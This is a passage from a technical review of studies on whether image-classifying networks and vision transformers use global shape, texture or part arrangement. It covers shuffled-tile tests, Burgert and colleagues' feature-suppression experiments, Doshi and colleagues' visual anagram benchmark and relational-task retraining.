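Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on texture. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on intact photographs, so they included an underfitting network as a control. This network was trained on unaltered photographs but fit them less closely than the standard network did. Its accuracy was similar to that of some adversarially trained networks. On the 4 by 4 grid, the strongly trained adversarial network scored 31 percentage points below the standard network, and the underfitting network scored 18 points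 below the standard network. More than half of the 31-point gap may therefore come from lower accuracy in general. The weakly trained adversarial network did about as well as the underfitting one.

The results also depend on the grid. The standard network beat the strongly trained one by 27 points on the 2 by 2 grid but by only 3 points on the 8 by 8 grid, where every network failed on most images. On Tiny ImageNet, whose photographs are only 64 pixels wide before enlargement, the standard network's accuracy fell to 66.7% on the coarsest grid and 24.9% on the next. The same grid therefore reduces accuracy more when the photographs have less detail to begin with.

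*Defective Convolutional Networks* (2019) and *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) also take greater sensitivity to shuffling as a sign that a network relies less on texture. But a network that responds strongly to contours may also respond strongly to the false contours where tiles meet.

### Vision transformers in 2021

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) found in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* that DeiT vision transformers lost less accuracy than convolutional networks on shuffled ImageNet photographs. DeiT-S also had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 of similar size. A network can therefore give more "shape" answers than another while depending less on where the tiles are.

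A transformer gets each patch's position from a set of numbers called a positional encoding. A version without this encoding still recognized objects reasonably well and was more robust to shuffling. The encoding thus seems to make the network somewhat sensitive to the patches' arrangement, but it isn't necessary for recognition.

The accuracy curve had an unexpected peak where the shuffling grid matched the 14 by 14 grid of patches that DeiT itself uses. These tiles are only 16 pixels wide, but moving them leaves the content of every patch intact. An 8 by 8 grid has larger tiles, yet its seams run through 132 of the 196 patches. For a transformer, then, the alignment of the two grids can matter as much as the size of the pieces. (*TransMix* (2021), which repeats the test, explains that its grid sizes count all the tiles, so 196 means 14 by 14.)

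DeiT's advantage over ResNet-50 disappeared after Naseer and colleagues trained it on stylized photographs. The models in their ordinary comparison also differed in both architecture and training, since DeiT normally learns from heavily altered images and their plain ResNet-50 did not. More recent tests have partly separated the effects of the two.

### Suppressing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) uses shuffling as part of a larger test. The test weakens one feature at a time and measures how much accuracy remains, rather than making shape and texture compete in one image. A 3 by 3 shuffle, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, is meant to suppress global shape, and a 6 by 6 shuffle, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, local shape. Texture is weakened with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar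 colour, smoothing surfaces while keeping strong edges. Converting to greyscale removes colour.

They chose 50 photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 classified with the most confidence. Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 written category names or clicked "not clear". Geirhos and colleagues had used silhouette-like icons as buttons, which might have encouraged people to rely on shape.

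The table shows the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
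| MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when fine texture was removed and almost three quarters when the photographs were cut into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. With modern training, ResNet-50 did about as well as ViT, so much of the early advantage of transformers may have come from their training.

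In a follow-up on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, shuffling again did more harm than smoothing. Classes kept an average of 24% of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid and 62% after smoothing, and shuffling was more harmful for 88% of them. Shuffling did unusually little harm to classes with a distinctive pattern, such as corn, zebra and stone wall. But the accuracy lost to smoothing also shows that texture matters more when a network must separate 1,000 classes than when it sorts clear examples into 16.

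### How people coped with shuffled photographs

People kept nearly all of their accuracy on the 3 by 3 grid. In the paired test, people should struggle once the arrangement is wrong, so by that standard this condition did not suppress global shape well enough. A tile 75 pixels wide can hold a dog's face, and shuffling the tiles also preserves the dog's fur and colour.

People also did better than every network on both shuffled sets, whereas VGG-19 had done better than people on scrambled silhouettes. These results don't conflict, because a black silhouette shows people little except the outline, while a photograph gives them many other ways to recognize the object. People can do without the original arrangement here, but they may still use it when it is available.

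The gap between people and the best networks also depends on the scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, almost the same as people. The basic ResNet-50 rose only to 36.1%. Neither rule quite matches the task people did, because they could decline to answer by clicking "not clear". But the choice of rule hardly affects the conclusion about ResNet-50.

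### How much of the loss comes from the seams

To test the effect of false edges, Burgert and colleagues copied two-pixel-wide strips along the seams of a shuffled photograph onto the intact one. This adds the grid lines without moving any tiles. The scores appear to be shares of the original accuracy, as before.

| Network | 4 by 4: lines only | 4 by 4: shuffled | 8 by 8: lines only | 8 by 8: shuffled |
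|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling was always worse than the lines alone, so false edges can't explain the whole loss, but they may explain a lot of it. For the basic ResNet-50, the lines alone produced 42% of the loss on the 4 by 4 grid and 49% on the 8 by 8 grid. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, they produced 80% of the small loss on the 4 by 4 grid.

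These percentages are rough. A thin strip has two edges while a real seam has one, and VGG-19's trouble with outlines suggests that networks can respond very differently to strips and seams. The strips also interrupt the object's contours. Nobody tested people on the strips alone, so we don't know how much the seams contribute to people's drop in accuracy.

The control also shows that "global" and "local" shape differ only in degree. If the control used the same photographs as the main test, the basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on 2×2 grids, 83% on 3×3, 55% on 4×4, 28% on 6×6 and 7% on 8×8. Accuracy falls steadily as the tiles shrink from 75 pixels, with no sign of a boundary between two kinds of shape.

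Another test rotated each tile in place. This keeps the rough layout of the photograph but breaks contours at the tile borders, and the pattern of results was similar to that from shuffling. A lot of the damage from shuffling therefore probably comes from broken contours and seams, not only from misplaced parts.

### What modern training teaches

CutMix may explain the improvement with modern training. Many recent training methods use this technique, which pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another and trains the network to recognize both objects. According to the training details that Burgert and colleagues list, the eight networks trained with CutMix kept at least 43.7% of their accuracy on the 6 by 6 grid, while the four trained without it kept at most 42.3%.

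The twelve networks differ in many other ways, so they can't prove that CutMix is responsible, and the list draws on several documents that may contain errors. In the control, modern training barely improved ResNet-50's score with the 8 by 8 lines alone, so the network did not simply learn to tolerate seams. CutMix could still have helped, because it also trains networks to name an object from a rectangular piece, which is much of what a shuffled photograph requires. Burgert and colleagues warn that some training methods resemble their test images.

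A high score after modern training therefore doesn't show that a network relies less on local shape in ordinary photographs. It may rely on the same features but have learned to recognize objects from fewer of them.

### An uneven comparison with texture

The conclusion that local shape matters more than texture assumes that the test suppressed both to a similar degree. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each remained in 800 photographs. By their measures, smoothing with the bilateral filter left 52% of the original texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the original shape. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, perhaps partly because it could still use the remaining texture.

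Both measures also have problems. The shape measure compares edges at the same positions before and after the change, so it drops when a tile moves even if every contour fragment inside the tile is intact. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether shuffling suppressed local or global shape. The texture measure compares the amount of fine variation and is capped at 100%. Seams between tiles add fine variation, so the shuffled photographs' score of 100% doesn't show that their texture stayed the same.

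The study is still strong evidence that convolutional networks don't depend mostly on fine texture, because the basic ResNet-50 correctly classified most of the smoothed photographs. It also shows that this network needs intact pieces larger than about 37 pixels to recognize objects. It is weaker evidence that the network relies on local shape, because a piece of that size contains more than contour.

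### Contour and texture in the same tile

Suppose a network recognizes a zebra from 56-pixel tiles. Tiles of this size preserve the curve of an ear and the stripes, so the network may have used either or both. If it fails with 28-pixel tiles, the smaller tiles may have broken the curve of the ear, but they have also broken up the stripes. *Exploring Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) also points out that smaller tiles distort texture more severely.

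A network's success or failure on shuffled photographs therefore cannot show whether it relies on contour fragments or texture. Shuffling can show how much the network depends on relations across tiles, but only if other evidence rules out the seams between tiles as the cause of its errors.

Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet and then adapted to several sets of photographs, on greyscale images that were either smoothed or shuffled. Accuracy was higher on the smoothed images, which keep the contours in place, than on the shuffled ones, which keep mainly texture.

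When the smoothed images were also shuffled, accuracy almost vanished. The study describes this condition as preserving only colour, but the smoothed tiles still contain contour fragments, so this is its closest test of fragments without texture or arrangement. The low accuracy suggests that small fragments are not enough by themselves, although the seams and the unfamiliar style could also have caused it. A clearer test would smooth the surfaces and then compare coarse grids with and without shuffling.

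### Scrambling without a grid

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, avoid seams by generating a new image that has the same features as a photograph in different places. They start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the image matches the photograph on certain statistics of VGG's responses. For filters i and j, with responses A at each position p, the statistic is

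G(i, j) = Σ A(i, p) × A(j, p), summed over all positions p

The product of two filters' responses, summed over all positions, is large when the filters tend to respond at the same place, wherever that is. If each response has strength 1, and filter 1 responds only at position 1 while filter 2 responds at positions 1 and 3, the sum is 1. It stays at 1 if both filters' responses move together, but falls to 0 if they no longer overlap. A new image made to match these sums therefore keeps local combinations of features but loses their layout.

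Each trial shows a photograph and two scrambled versions of it, and the task is to pick the image that differs most from the other two. Random guessing is correct 33% of the time. Thirty-two people saw the three images for 0.8 seconds and had 2 seconds in total to answer. For networks, Wen and colleagues compared the images' final-layer features and took the image furthest from the other two on average as the network's answer.

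| Observer | Photograph identified |
|---|---|
| People | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylized photographs | 52.6% |
| ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, trained with labels | 70.9%, 54.8% and 68.5% |
| ViT-B trained without labels (DINO) | 74.9% |
| ViT-B trained to fill in missing patches (MAE) | 93.7% |

The network trained only on stylized photographs did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 despite its high shape bias, which agrees with the results on Frankenstein silhouettes. Training mattered more than architecture, since the same ViT-B scored from 55% to 94% depending on its training. Wen and colleagues could recover a patch's position much more easily from the deeper layers of the MAE network than from those of the network trained with labels.

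The test has its own confounds. Both scrambled images come from the same process, so a network could pick out the photograph by detecting traces of that process in them. This may have helped the MAE network, which was trained to reconstruct pixels and did better than people. The test also uses VGG to define which features count as "the same", and another network or a person may detect differences that VGG misses.

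To succeed, a network must also represent the two scrambled images as similar, perhaps because neither contains a recognizable object. Sensitivity to arrangement is not enough, because the scrambled images also differ from each other in layout. A network equally sensitive to all differences in layout might represent all three images as about equally different.

Wen and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 with 1,000 extra classes, one for the scrambled version of each ordinary class. The network identified the photograph in 98.6% of trials and lost no accuracy on ordinary photographs. An ordinary convolutional network can evidently learn to tell photographs from scrambled versions, though again perhaps from traces of the scrambling process. Accuracy on stylized photographs stayed at about 25%, compared with 52% after training that included such images.

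### People's choices and their visual cortex

In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) used a similar task to compare people's choices, their brain activity and convolutional networks. People easily picked out the natural object from images with the same complex features in scrambled positions, but ImageNet-trained networks did not.

Jagadeesh and Gardner recorded activity in regions of the human visual cortex that respond selectively to categories such as faces, and built models that used the recordings to pick the odd image out. These models also failed to identify the natural object, so by this measure the visual cortex looked much like the networks. Noise in the recordings doesn't fully explain this failure, because the same kind of model could predict how people categorized images.

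People could do the task, so they must still have information about the arrangement somewhere. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the brain responses differently for each image, the weighted responses were more selective for the natural arrangement. The cortex therefore seems to carry information about arrangement that doesn't show up in a simple comparison of its overall responses.

The same may be true of the networks in Wen and colleagues' test, which gave every feature in the final layer a fixed role in the comparison. A low score shows that arrangement has little influence on the overall distance between images, but the features may still contain information about arrangement. Comparing people's choices with a network's raw features also favors people, because their choices already reflect whatever the rest of the brain does with the cortex's responses.

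Recordings from neurons suggest that the relative response to textures and objects changes along the visual pathway. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* used neurons' responses to guide two image generators, one tending to produce textures and the other objects. From earlier to later areas, the balance gradually shifted towards the object generator. The generators also differ in design and training, so the shift can't be attributed to the arrangement of features alone.

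## Pairs of objects built from the same tiles

Shuffling a photograph tests how well a network recognizes an object whose parts are out of place, but not whether it can tell apart two objects that differ only in arrangement. Doshi and colleagues tested this with visual anagrams, sets of 16 square tiles that form one animal in one order and another in a different order. The same tiles might form a wolf and an elephant. A network that only adds up the evidence from each tile can't tell which of the two animals a picture shows.

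### How a diffusion model makes an anagram

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step. A network estimates which part of the current image is noise, guided by a written description of the desired picture. Doshi and colleagues adapted a method that combines two estimates at every step. For a wolf and an elephant, the model estimates the noise in the current image as if it showed a wolf. It then rearranges the tiles into the other order and estimates the noise as if the result showed an elephant. Finally, it moves the tiles of the elephant estimate back to their original places and adds the two estimates:

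combined noise = N(z, wolf) + P⁻¹[N(P(z), elephant)]

Here z is the current image, N is the noise estimate, P rearranges the tiles and P⁻¹ puts them back. Each step therefore adjusts every tile to suit both arrangements. A tile that belongs to the wolf's leg in one arrangement and the elephant's trunk in the other might end up as a dark, slightly curved band that can pass for either.

The descriptions specified a painting of each animal with a "simple black paint texture" on grey, so that colour and surface would provide few clues to which animal it was. The nine animals are the same as in Baker and Elder's silhouettes. There are 72 pairs, which is also the number of ordered pairs of different animals that nine animals can form (9 × 8).

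The two pictures in a pair may not have exactly the same content when they reach a network. Doshi and colleagues crop the images from 256 pixels wide to the central 224, which removes 44% of the area of a 64-pixel corner tile but none of a tile in the middle. They also mention rotating the tiles, although their formulas only describe moving them. If some tiles are rotated, their edges have different orientations in the two pictures, and this alone could change a network's response.

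### Scoring both pictures

The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a model names both animals correctly:

score = pairs with both animals correct / all pairs

A model that guesses among nine animals gets both pictures in a pair right 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the time, or 1.2%, which is less than one pair in 72. For networks with ImageNet labels, Doshi and colleagues use the highest-scoring label for each animal. This favours animals with many labels, such as the lizard, but hardly changes the chance level.

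Suppose a wolf picture and an elephant picture are built from the same tiles, which give "wolf" 6 points, "elephant" 5 and every other animal less. A network that only adds up tiles labels both pictures "wolf", so it gets one picture right but no credit for the pair. Now suppose the network also has units that detect the arrangement of the tiles and give 2 extra points to the animal it forms. "Wolf" then wins by 8 to 5 in the wolf picture and "elephant" wins by 7 to 6 in the elephant picture, so the network gets credit for the pair. If these units add only half a point, "elephant" loses by 5.5 to 6 in the elephant picture, and the network gets no credit for the pair even though it responds to the arrangement.

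A low score can also mean that a network has trouble recognizing black painted animals. If its answers to the two pictures are unrelated, its score is the square of its accuracy on single pictures, so 41% accuracy gives a score of 17% and 88% gives 77%. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram pictures, but the network that only adds up tiles also gets half of these right. Comparing each model's score with the square of its single-picture accuracy would help, because a score well below the square would suggest that the shared tiles pull both answers towards the same animal.

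### Large differences at similar accuracy

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The table shows the main scores from the article, with the number of pairs calculated from the percentages.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet top-one accuracy | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Labelled images | 41.38% | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Labelled images | 55.08% | 1.38% | 1 |
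| BagNet-33 | Labelled images | 61.28% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled images | – | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled images | 76.35% | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 74.96% | 77.78% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | – | 77.78% | 56 |

The supervised ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP version have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. With only 72 pairs, smaller differences are less certain, and the five-pair gap between ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT-B/16 could easily be due to chance. To check the results, Doshi and colleagues generated 1,440 pairs and retested all the models. The new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99, so the broad ranking doesn't depend on the original 72 pairs.

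For comparison, people saw each of the 144 pictures for three quarters of a second, followed by half a second of noise, and then chose one of nine animal icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score in a chart and describe the best models as approaching it, but they don't state the score or the number of participants in the text. People also saw both pictures of every pair, which may have helped them learn the style.

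### Training and architecture

The gap between the two versions of ViT-B/16 shows that architecture alone doesn't determine the score. Doshi and colleagues attribute high scores mainly to training that makes local and global views agree. In DINOv2, for instance, one network receives small crops of an image and learns to match the output of another network that receives larger views, so it has to predict something about the whole image from a small part. Language training may have a similar effect, because a caption describes the whole image.

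This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways. SigLIP was trained on far more images than the supervised ViT-B/16, and probably on many more drawings and paintings. It also classified images by comparing them with written category names, while the supervised network used ImageNet labels. Some of SigLIP's advantage may therefore come from training on more images in this style or from its classification method.

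The effect of architecture is harder to isolate. The article names only transformers among its top models, but it lists no convolutional network trained with DINOv2's method or on images with text. It does list three ConvNeXt networks, but their scores appear only in a chart. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) say in *When Models See Wholes* that supervised convolutional networks and supervised vision transformers both fail the test. If supervised training limits the performance of both architectures, the low scores of ordinary convolutional networks are not good evidence of a limit on convolution.

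An earlier study offers a small hint that training without labels is not enough. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much altering a photograph changed the responses of 92 models. Their index is a model's tolerance to moving, rotating and resizing the image, minus its tolerance to shuffling the image's tiles. Scores were modest at best, including those of three convolutional networks trained without labels. But sensitivity to rotation also lowers the index, and it may have little to do with how a network processes arrangement.

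Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Holistic Vision in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a standard convolutional network alongside a BagNet and penalized it for learning the same features. In the training images, both the shape and the colour of a digit identified it. When they shuffled the colours, the standard network correctly named 42.6% of the digits, while the BagNet fell to chance, 10%. When only colour remained, the standard network's accuracy was 21.67% and the BagNet's 80.17%. Training can therefore steer a convolutional network away from a local cue, but this network may have recognized digits by their individual curves and corners rather than by how those parts were arranged.

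### Absolute and relative positions

A standard vision transformer encodes each patch's absolute position. Other versions make attention depend on the distance and direction between two patches. Rotary encoding, for example, rotates each patch's internal vectors by an angle proportional to the patch's position. The rotations of patches at positions 3 and 7 differ by four steps, as do those of patches at positions 5 and 9, so the network can recognize the same relation in a different part of the image.

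Doshi and colleagues compared versions of the supervised ViT-B/16 with different encodings:

| Position encoding | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|
| Learned absolute positions | 23.61% |
| Relative positions | 38.89% |
| Rotary | 51.38% |
| Rotary and absolute | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.61% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute | 52.77% |

The four rotary versions differ by at most three pairs, so their ranking means little, but each solves at least twice as many pairs as the standard version. Supervised training therefore doesn't always lead to failure, contrary to the summary in the 2026 abstract. The article doesn't say whether these versions were trained with the same recipe as the standard network. This matters because modern training alone greatly improved ResNet-50's accuracy on shuffled photographs.

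### Shape bias can rise without the score

Training on stylized images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest responses in each layer all increased shape bias but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Across all models, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

Doshi and colleagues used a corrected version of shape bias that also takes accuracy into account:

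corrected bias = √[S / (S + T)] × √(S / all trials)

S and T are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture, respectively. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets a corrected score of 25% instead of the usual 80%, while one with 80% and 20% still gets 80%. The correction removes a flaw, but the corrected score still doesn't measure arrangement. It rose substantially when the researchers removed conflicting texture from the background, even though the networks and the objects' shapes stayed the same.

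The 2024 index shows a similar pattern. Training on stylized images greatly raised ResNet-50's shape bias but raised its index only from 0.2419 to 0.2497. Adversarial training raised shape bias by 0.511 and the index by 0.08, which is small on a scale from 0 to 1 but about a third of the ordinary ResNet-50's index.

If shape means arrangement, the anagram results cast doubt on Zhang and Zhu's conclusion from shuffled photographs that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. The results don't rule out a small gain in sensitivity to arrangement, because a decline in ordinary recognition could have offset it in the score.

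### Cues where tiles meet

A network could solve an anagram from small details where the tiles meet. For example, two tiles might form an elephant's eye where they touch in one arrangement but not in the other. Doshi and colleagues use BagNets to test this strategy, because BagNets can register small details at the joins but can't relate distant parts. The BagNets' scores of 1.38% to 5.5% suggest that such details are not enough.

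This control has two weaknesses. BagNet-17 had already failed to recognize plain silhouettes, so BagNets may score low because they can't handle the black paint, regardless of what the joins contain. Their receptive fields also span at most 33 pixels, about half the width of a tile. Two neighbouring tiles span 128 pixels and might form a whole head, which a network with larger receptive fields could recognize without using its position on the body.

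A model therefore needs information from more than one tile to succeed on anagrams, but it doesn't necessarily need the arrangement of the whole animal. This would explain how a model could score high on anagrams yet be unaffected by the flip in the Frankenstein test, which leaves the head and legs intact. Flipping half of an anagram animal would show whether high-scoring models also use the relation between the two halves.

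The supervised ViT-B/16 happens to provide another check, because after cropping, the tile borders fall exactly on the borders of its 16-pixel patches and no patch contains a join. Apart from the cropped margins and any rotation of the tiles, the network receives the same patches from both pictures, but at different positions. It can use the joins only by combining patches through attention.

### Blocking nearby or distant patches

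To find out how DINOv2-B/14 solves the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches could exchange information. The network divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. In a chosen layer, each patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps in one condition, and only to patches further away in the other. The class token, an extra vector that collects information for the final answer, could always attend to every patch.

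Allowing only nearby patches greatly reduced the score, especially in the middle layers, while allowing only distant patches had little effect. The supervised ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. A further test restricted several layers at once in four sizes of DINOv2, and the middle layers were again the hardest to replace.

The two conditions block very different numbers of patches, though. Only 13 of the 256 patches, including the patch itself, are within two steps, so the first condition blocks about 95% of the patches and the second only about 5%. Allowing 13 distant patches instead of 13 nearby ones would separate the effect of distance from the effect of how many are blocked.

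The threshold for "distant" is also low. Two steps cover 28 pixels, while a tile is 64 pixels wide, so many of the supposedly long-range interactions take place within one tile. The test shows that DINOv2 needs to combine information over more than a very small neighbourhood. Showing whether it relates parts on opposite sides of the animal would require larger limits, of five or ten steps.

### From shared tiles to shared animals

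Doshi and colleagues also compared each layer's responses to the two pictures in a pair, using 60 pairs of each of three kinds: the same tiles showing different animals, different tiles showing different animals, and different tiles showing the same animal. Responses should be most similar for pictures with the same tiles if the layer responds mainly to tiles, and for pictures of the same animal if it responds to the animal.

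In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, two pictures produced more similar responses if they were built from the same tiles. Just after the middle of the network, showing the same animal also began to make the responses more similar, and by the last layers sharing tiles no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, shared tiles had the largest effect in every layer, and responses to pictures of the same animal became only slightly more similar at the end of the network.

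Across all models, the score correlated positively with the animal's influence in the last layer (0.80) and negatively with the tiles' influence (−0.70). These correlations add little independent evidence, because a network that names both animals correctly almost has to separate them in its last layer. The gradual change in EVA-CLIP is better evidence of how the network reaches its answer.

*When Models See Wholes* adds that high-scoring models preserve the layout of the patches into their deeper layers while adding information from distant patches to the representation of each one. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that DINOv2 keeps the two-dimensional grid of positions through all its layers, unlike a supervised transformer. A network that loses the positions of its patches would have trouble determining how they fit together, but a preserved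 layout doesn't by itself prove that the network uses it.

### Twelve pairs and the claim of no global shape

ResNet-50 solved 12 of the 72 pairs, while guessing among nine animals would solve about one. If the two pictures in a pair contain the same tiles, a network that only adds up the tiles' contents can't solve any pairs. ResNet-50's result therefore counts against the claim that convolutional networks "have no access" to global shape, at least if that claim means that nothing beyond small fragments affects their answers.

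But the chance level of 1 in 81 may be too low for this argument. The tiles have to suit both animals, so a network may use them to narrow the answer to wolf or elephant. If small irrelevant differences then decide between the two, the four possible pairs of answers are equally likely and only one is correct. Such a network would score 25%, more than ResNet-50 or the supervised ViT-B/16, without using the arrangement correctly.

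Counting the pairs in which a network swaps the two names would test this explanation. A network that guesses between the two animals should swap them about as often as it names both correctly. If ResNet-50 named 12 pairs correctly and swapped only one or two, it would have to be using some information about how the tiles fit together.

Even then, the network might be using an animal's head that spans two tiles, not the layout of the whole animal. ResNet-50 may therefore be somewhat sensitive to arrangement, but its score shows that this sensitivity rarely outweighs the effect of the shared tiles.

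### The limits of generated animals

The diffusion model provides the standard for what a good wolf or elephant looks like. It may produce certain poses more often, or make one animal clearer than the other when it can't match both descriptions. Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures may cover only some of the ways parts can form an object. Generating 1,440 pairs reduces the effect of chance, but all the pairs come from the same method and so share any biases it has.

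Researchers have met related problems with visual anagrams that show a different object when rotated. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) generated 100 candidate images meant to look like a duck one way up and a rabbit when turned. A separate vision-language model then named each view five times to filter out unclear images. This filter is useful, but it may favour models that recognize the same images as the filtering model.

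Images with the same pixels can still differ in other ways. In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, people viewed anagrams that looked animate in one orientation and inanimate in another. The journal judged the evidence solid but cautioned that remaining configural cues of intermediate size might contribute to the effects. Rearranging the tiles in tile anagrams can also create or remove parts of intermediate size where the tiles meet.

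The score does predict some results on other images. It correlates at 0.81 with robustness to noise and at 0.76 with reliance on the object instead of the background, compared with 0.62 and 0.32 for corrected shape bias. But models with more training data may do better on all of these tests, so the correlations don't show that sensitivity to arrangement causes the robustness.

### Arrangement in multimodal models

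In vision-language models, an encoder passes the image to the language model as a sequence of vectors called visual tokens. Several 2026 studies disturb the positions of these tokens, which is related but not equivalent to the anagram test.

*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shuffling the image tokens changed the accuracy of 13 models by a median of 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy was 5 points lower with an irrelevant image than with text alone, so the models did process the visual input. They could still be using arrangement even though shuffling had little effect, because the encoder combines information from different patches before the shuffle, and many questions may not depend on where things are.

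Positions matter much more for questions about left and right. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) describes changing the position codes in Qwen and InternVL models without changing the image. In one Qwen model, randomly reordering the columns reversed half as many answers as mirroring the codes. Changes that kept the two objects in the correct order still reversed 17% to 44% of answers, depending on the model, so part of this effect is general disruption.

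These questions concern relations between separate objects. A test with 100 printed words comes closer to measuring how models represent the arrangement of parts within one object. With altered position codes, the models tended to read the letters in reverse order, although they also became worse at recognizing the letters. Their representation of how a word's letters are arranged therefore seems to depend partly on the codes, at least when the task is to read the letters in sequence.

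*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a different ability, separating an object from its background. For most of the recent vision transformers tested, simple classifiers trained on the model's responses could still tell object from background after random textures replaced the original ones. These transformers evidently represent something about shape that VGG-19, which failed on outlines, showed little sign of representing. But a contour can show which side of it belongs to the object without showing how the object's parts fit together.

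Newer tests are designed more directly for large vision-language models. *TopoPerception* (2025) tests global visual perception, and *JigShape* (2026) uses jigsaw puzzles to test geometric reasoning. But a model may be able to solve a jigsaw without recognizing the finished picture, or the reverse. To compare vision-language models directly with the 86 models in Doshi and colleagues' test, researchers could show them the two pictures of each anagram pair in separate conversations, with the same nine possible answers.

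## Networks trained on spatial relations between parts

Most of the networks described so far had learned only to name objects in photographs, so their insensitivity to the arrangement of parts may come from their architecture or from their training. To find out which, researchers have trained networks on tasks where the answer depends on a spatial relation, then changed the figures while keeping the relation the same. The retraining on circles and squares was an early attempt, but a network could solve that task from a long enough contour fragment.

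### Three relations, two networks

Baker and colleagues (2023) asked whether convolutional networks' weakness with global shape was part of a wider weakness with relations. Convolution adds up particular values at particular neighbouring positions, whereas the relation "the same shape as" can hold between any two shapes. They call a relation abstract if a system can detect it regardless of which things it relates. For example, a black patch between two white ones is a concrete relation, while the pattern ABA is abstract because A and B can stand for anything.

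They took AlexNet and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and retrained them on three tasks with two possible answers each:

- **Same or different.** Each image contained two rounded shapes from a set of 20, at random positions and sizes. The network had to answer whether the two had the same shape.
- **Inside or outside.** Each image contained one closed contour, 22 open pieces of similar contours and a red dot. The network had to answer whether the dot was inside the closed contour.
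- **More or fewer.** Each image contained two polygons with three to five sides, one of them with a red dot at its centre. The network had to answer whether that polygon had more sides than the other.

The first three columns of results show accuracy on held-out images of the same kind as the training images. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | AlexNet, last layer retrained | AlexNet, all layers retrained | ResNet-50, all layers retrained | New figures: AlexNet (all layers) | New figures: ResNet-50 |
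|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 54.4% | 82.2% | 56.0% | 58% (new shapes), 50% (rectangles) | 45%, 50% |
| Inside or outside | 51.0% | 74.0% | 99.8% | 57% to 65% | 59.7% to 76.7% |
| More or fewer | 84.4% | 99.7% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

(The abstract gives 82.2% as the result of retraining only the last layer, but the results section makes clear that it comes from retraining all of them.)

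People learned the same tasks from 150 images. They were told whether each answer was right, but not what the rule was. Six students took part in each of the first two experiments and twelve people in the third. On the same-or-different task, participants were about 90% correct after the first 50 images. In all three experiments, their accuracy on the new figures was well above chance and not reliably different from their accuracy at the end of training.

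The comparison somewhat favors people because they already knew what "same", "inside" and "more" mean. They only had to learn from the 150 images which relation mattered, while the networks had to learn the relation itself. But this doesn't explain why a network that answers almost perfectly on triangles, squares and pentagons drops to chance on polygons with more sides.

### Solving a relational task without the relation

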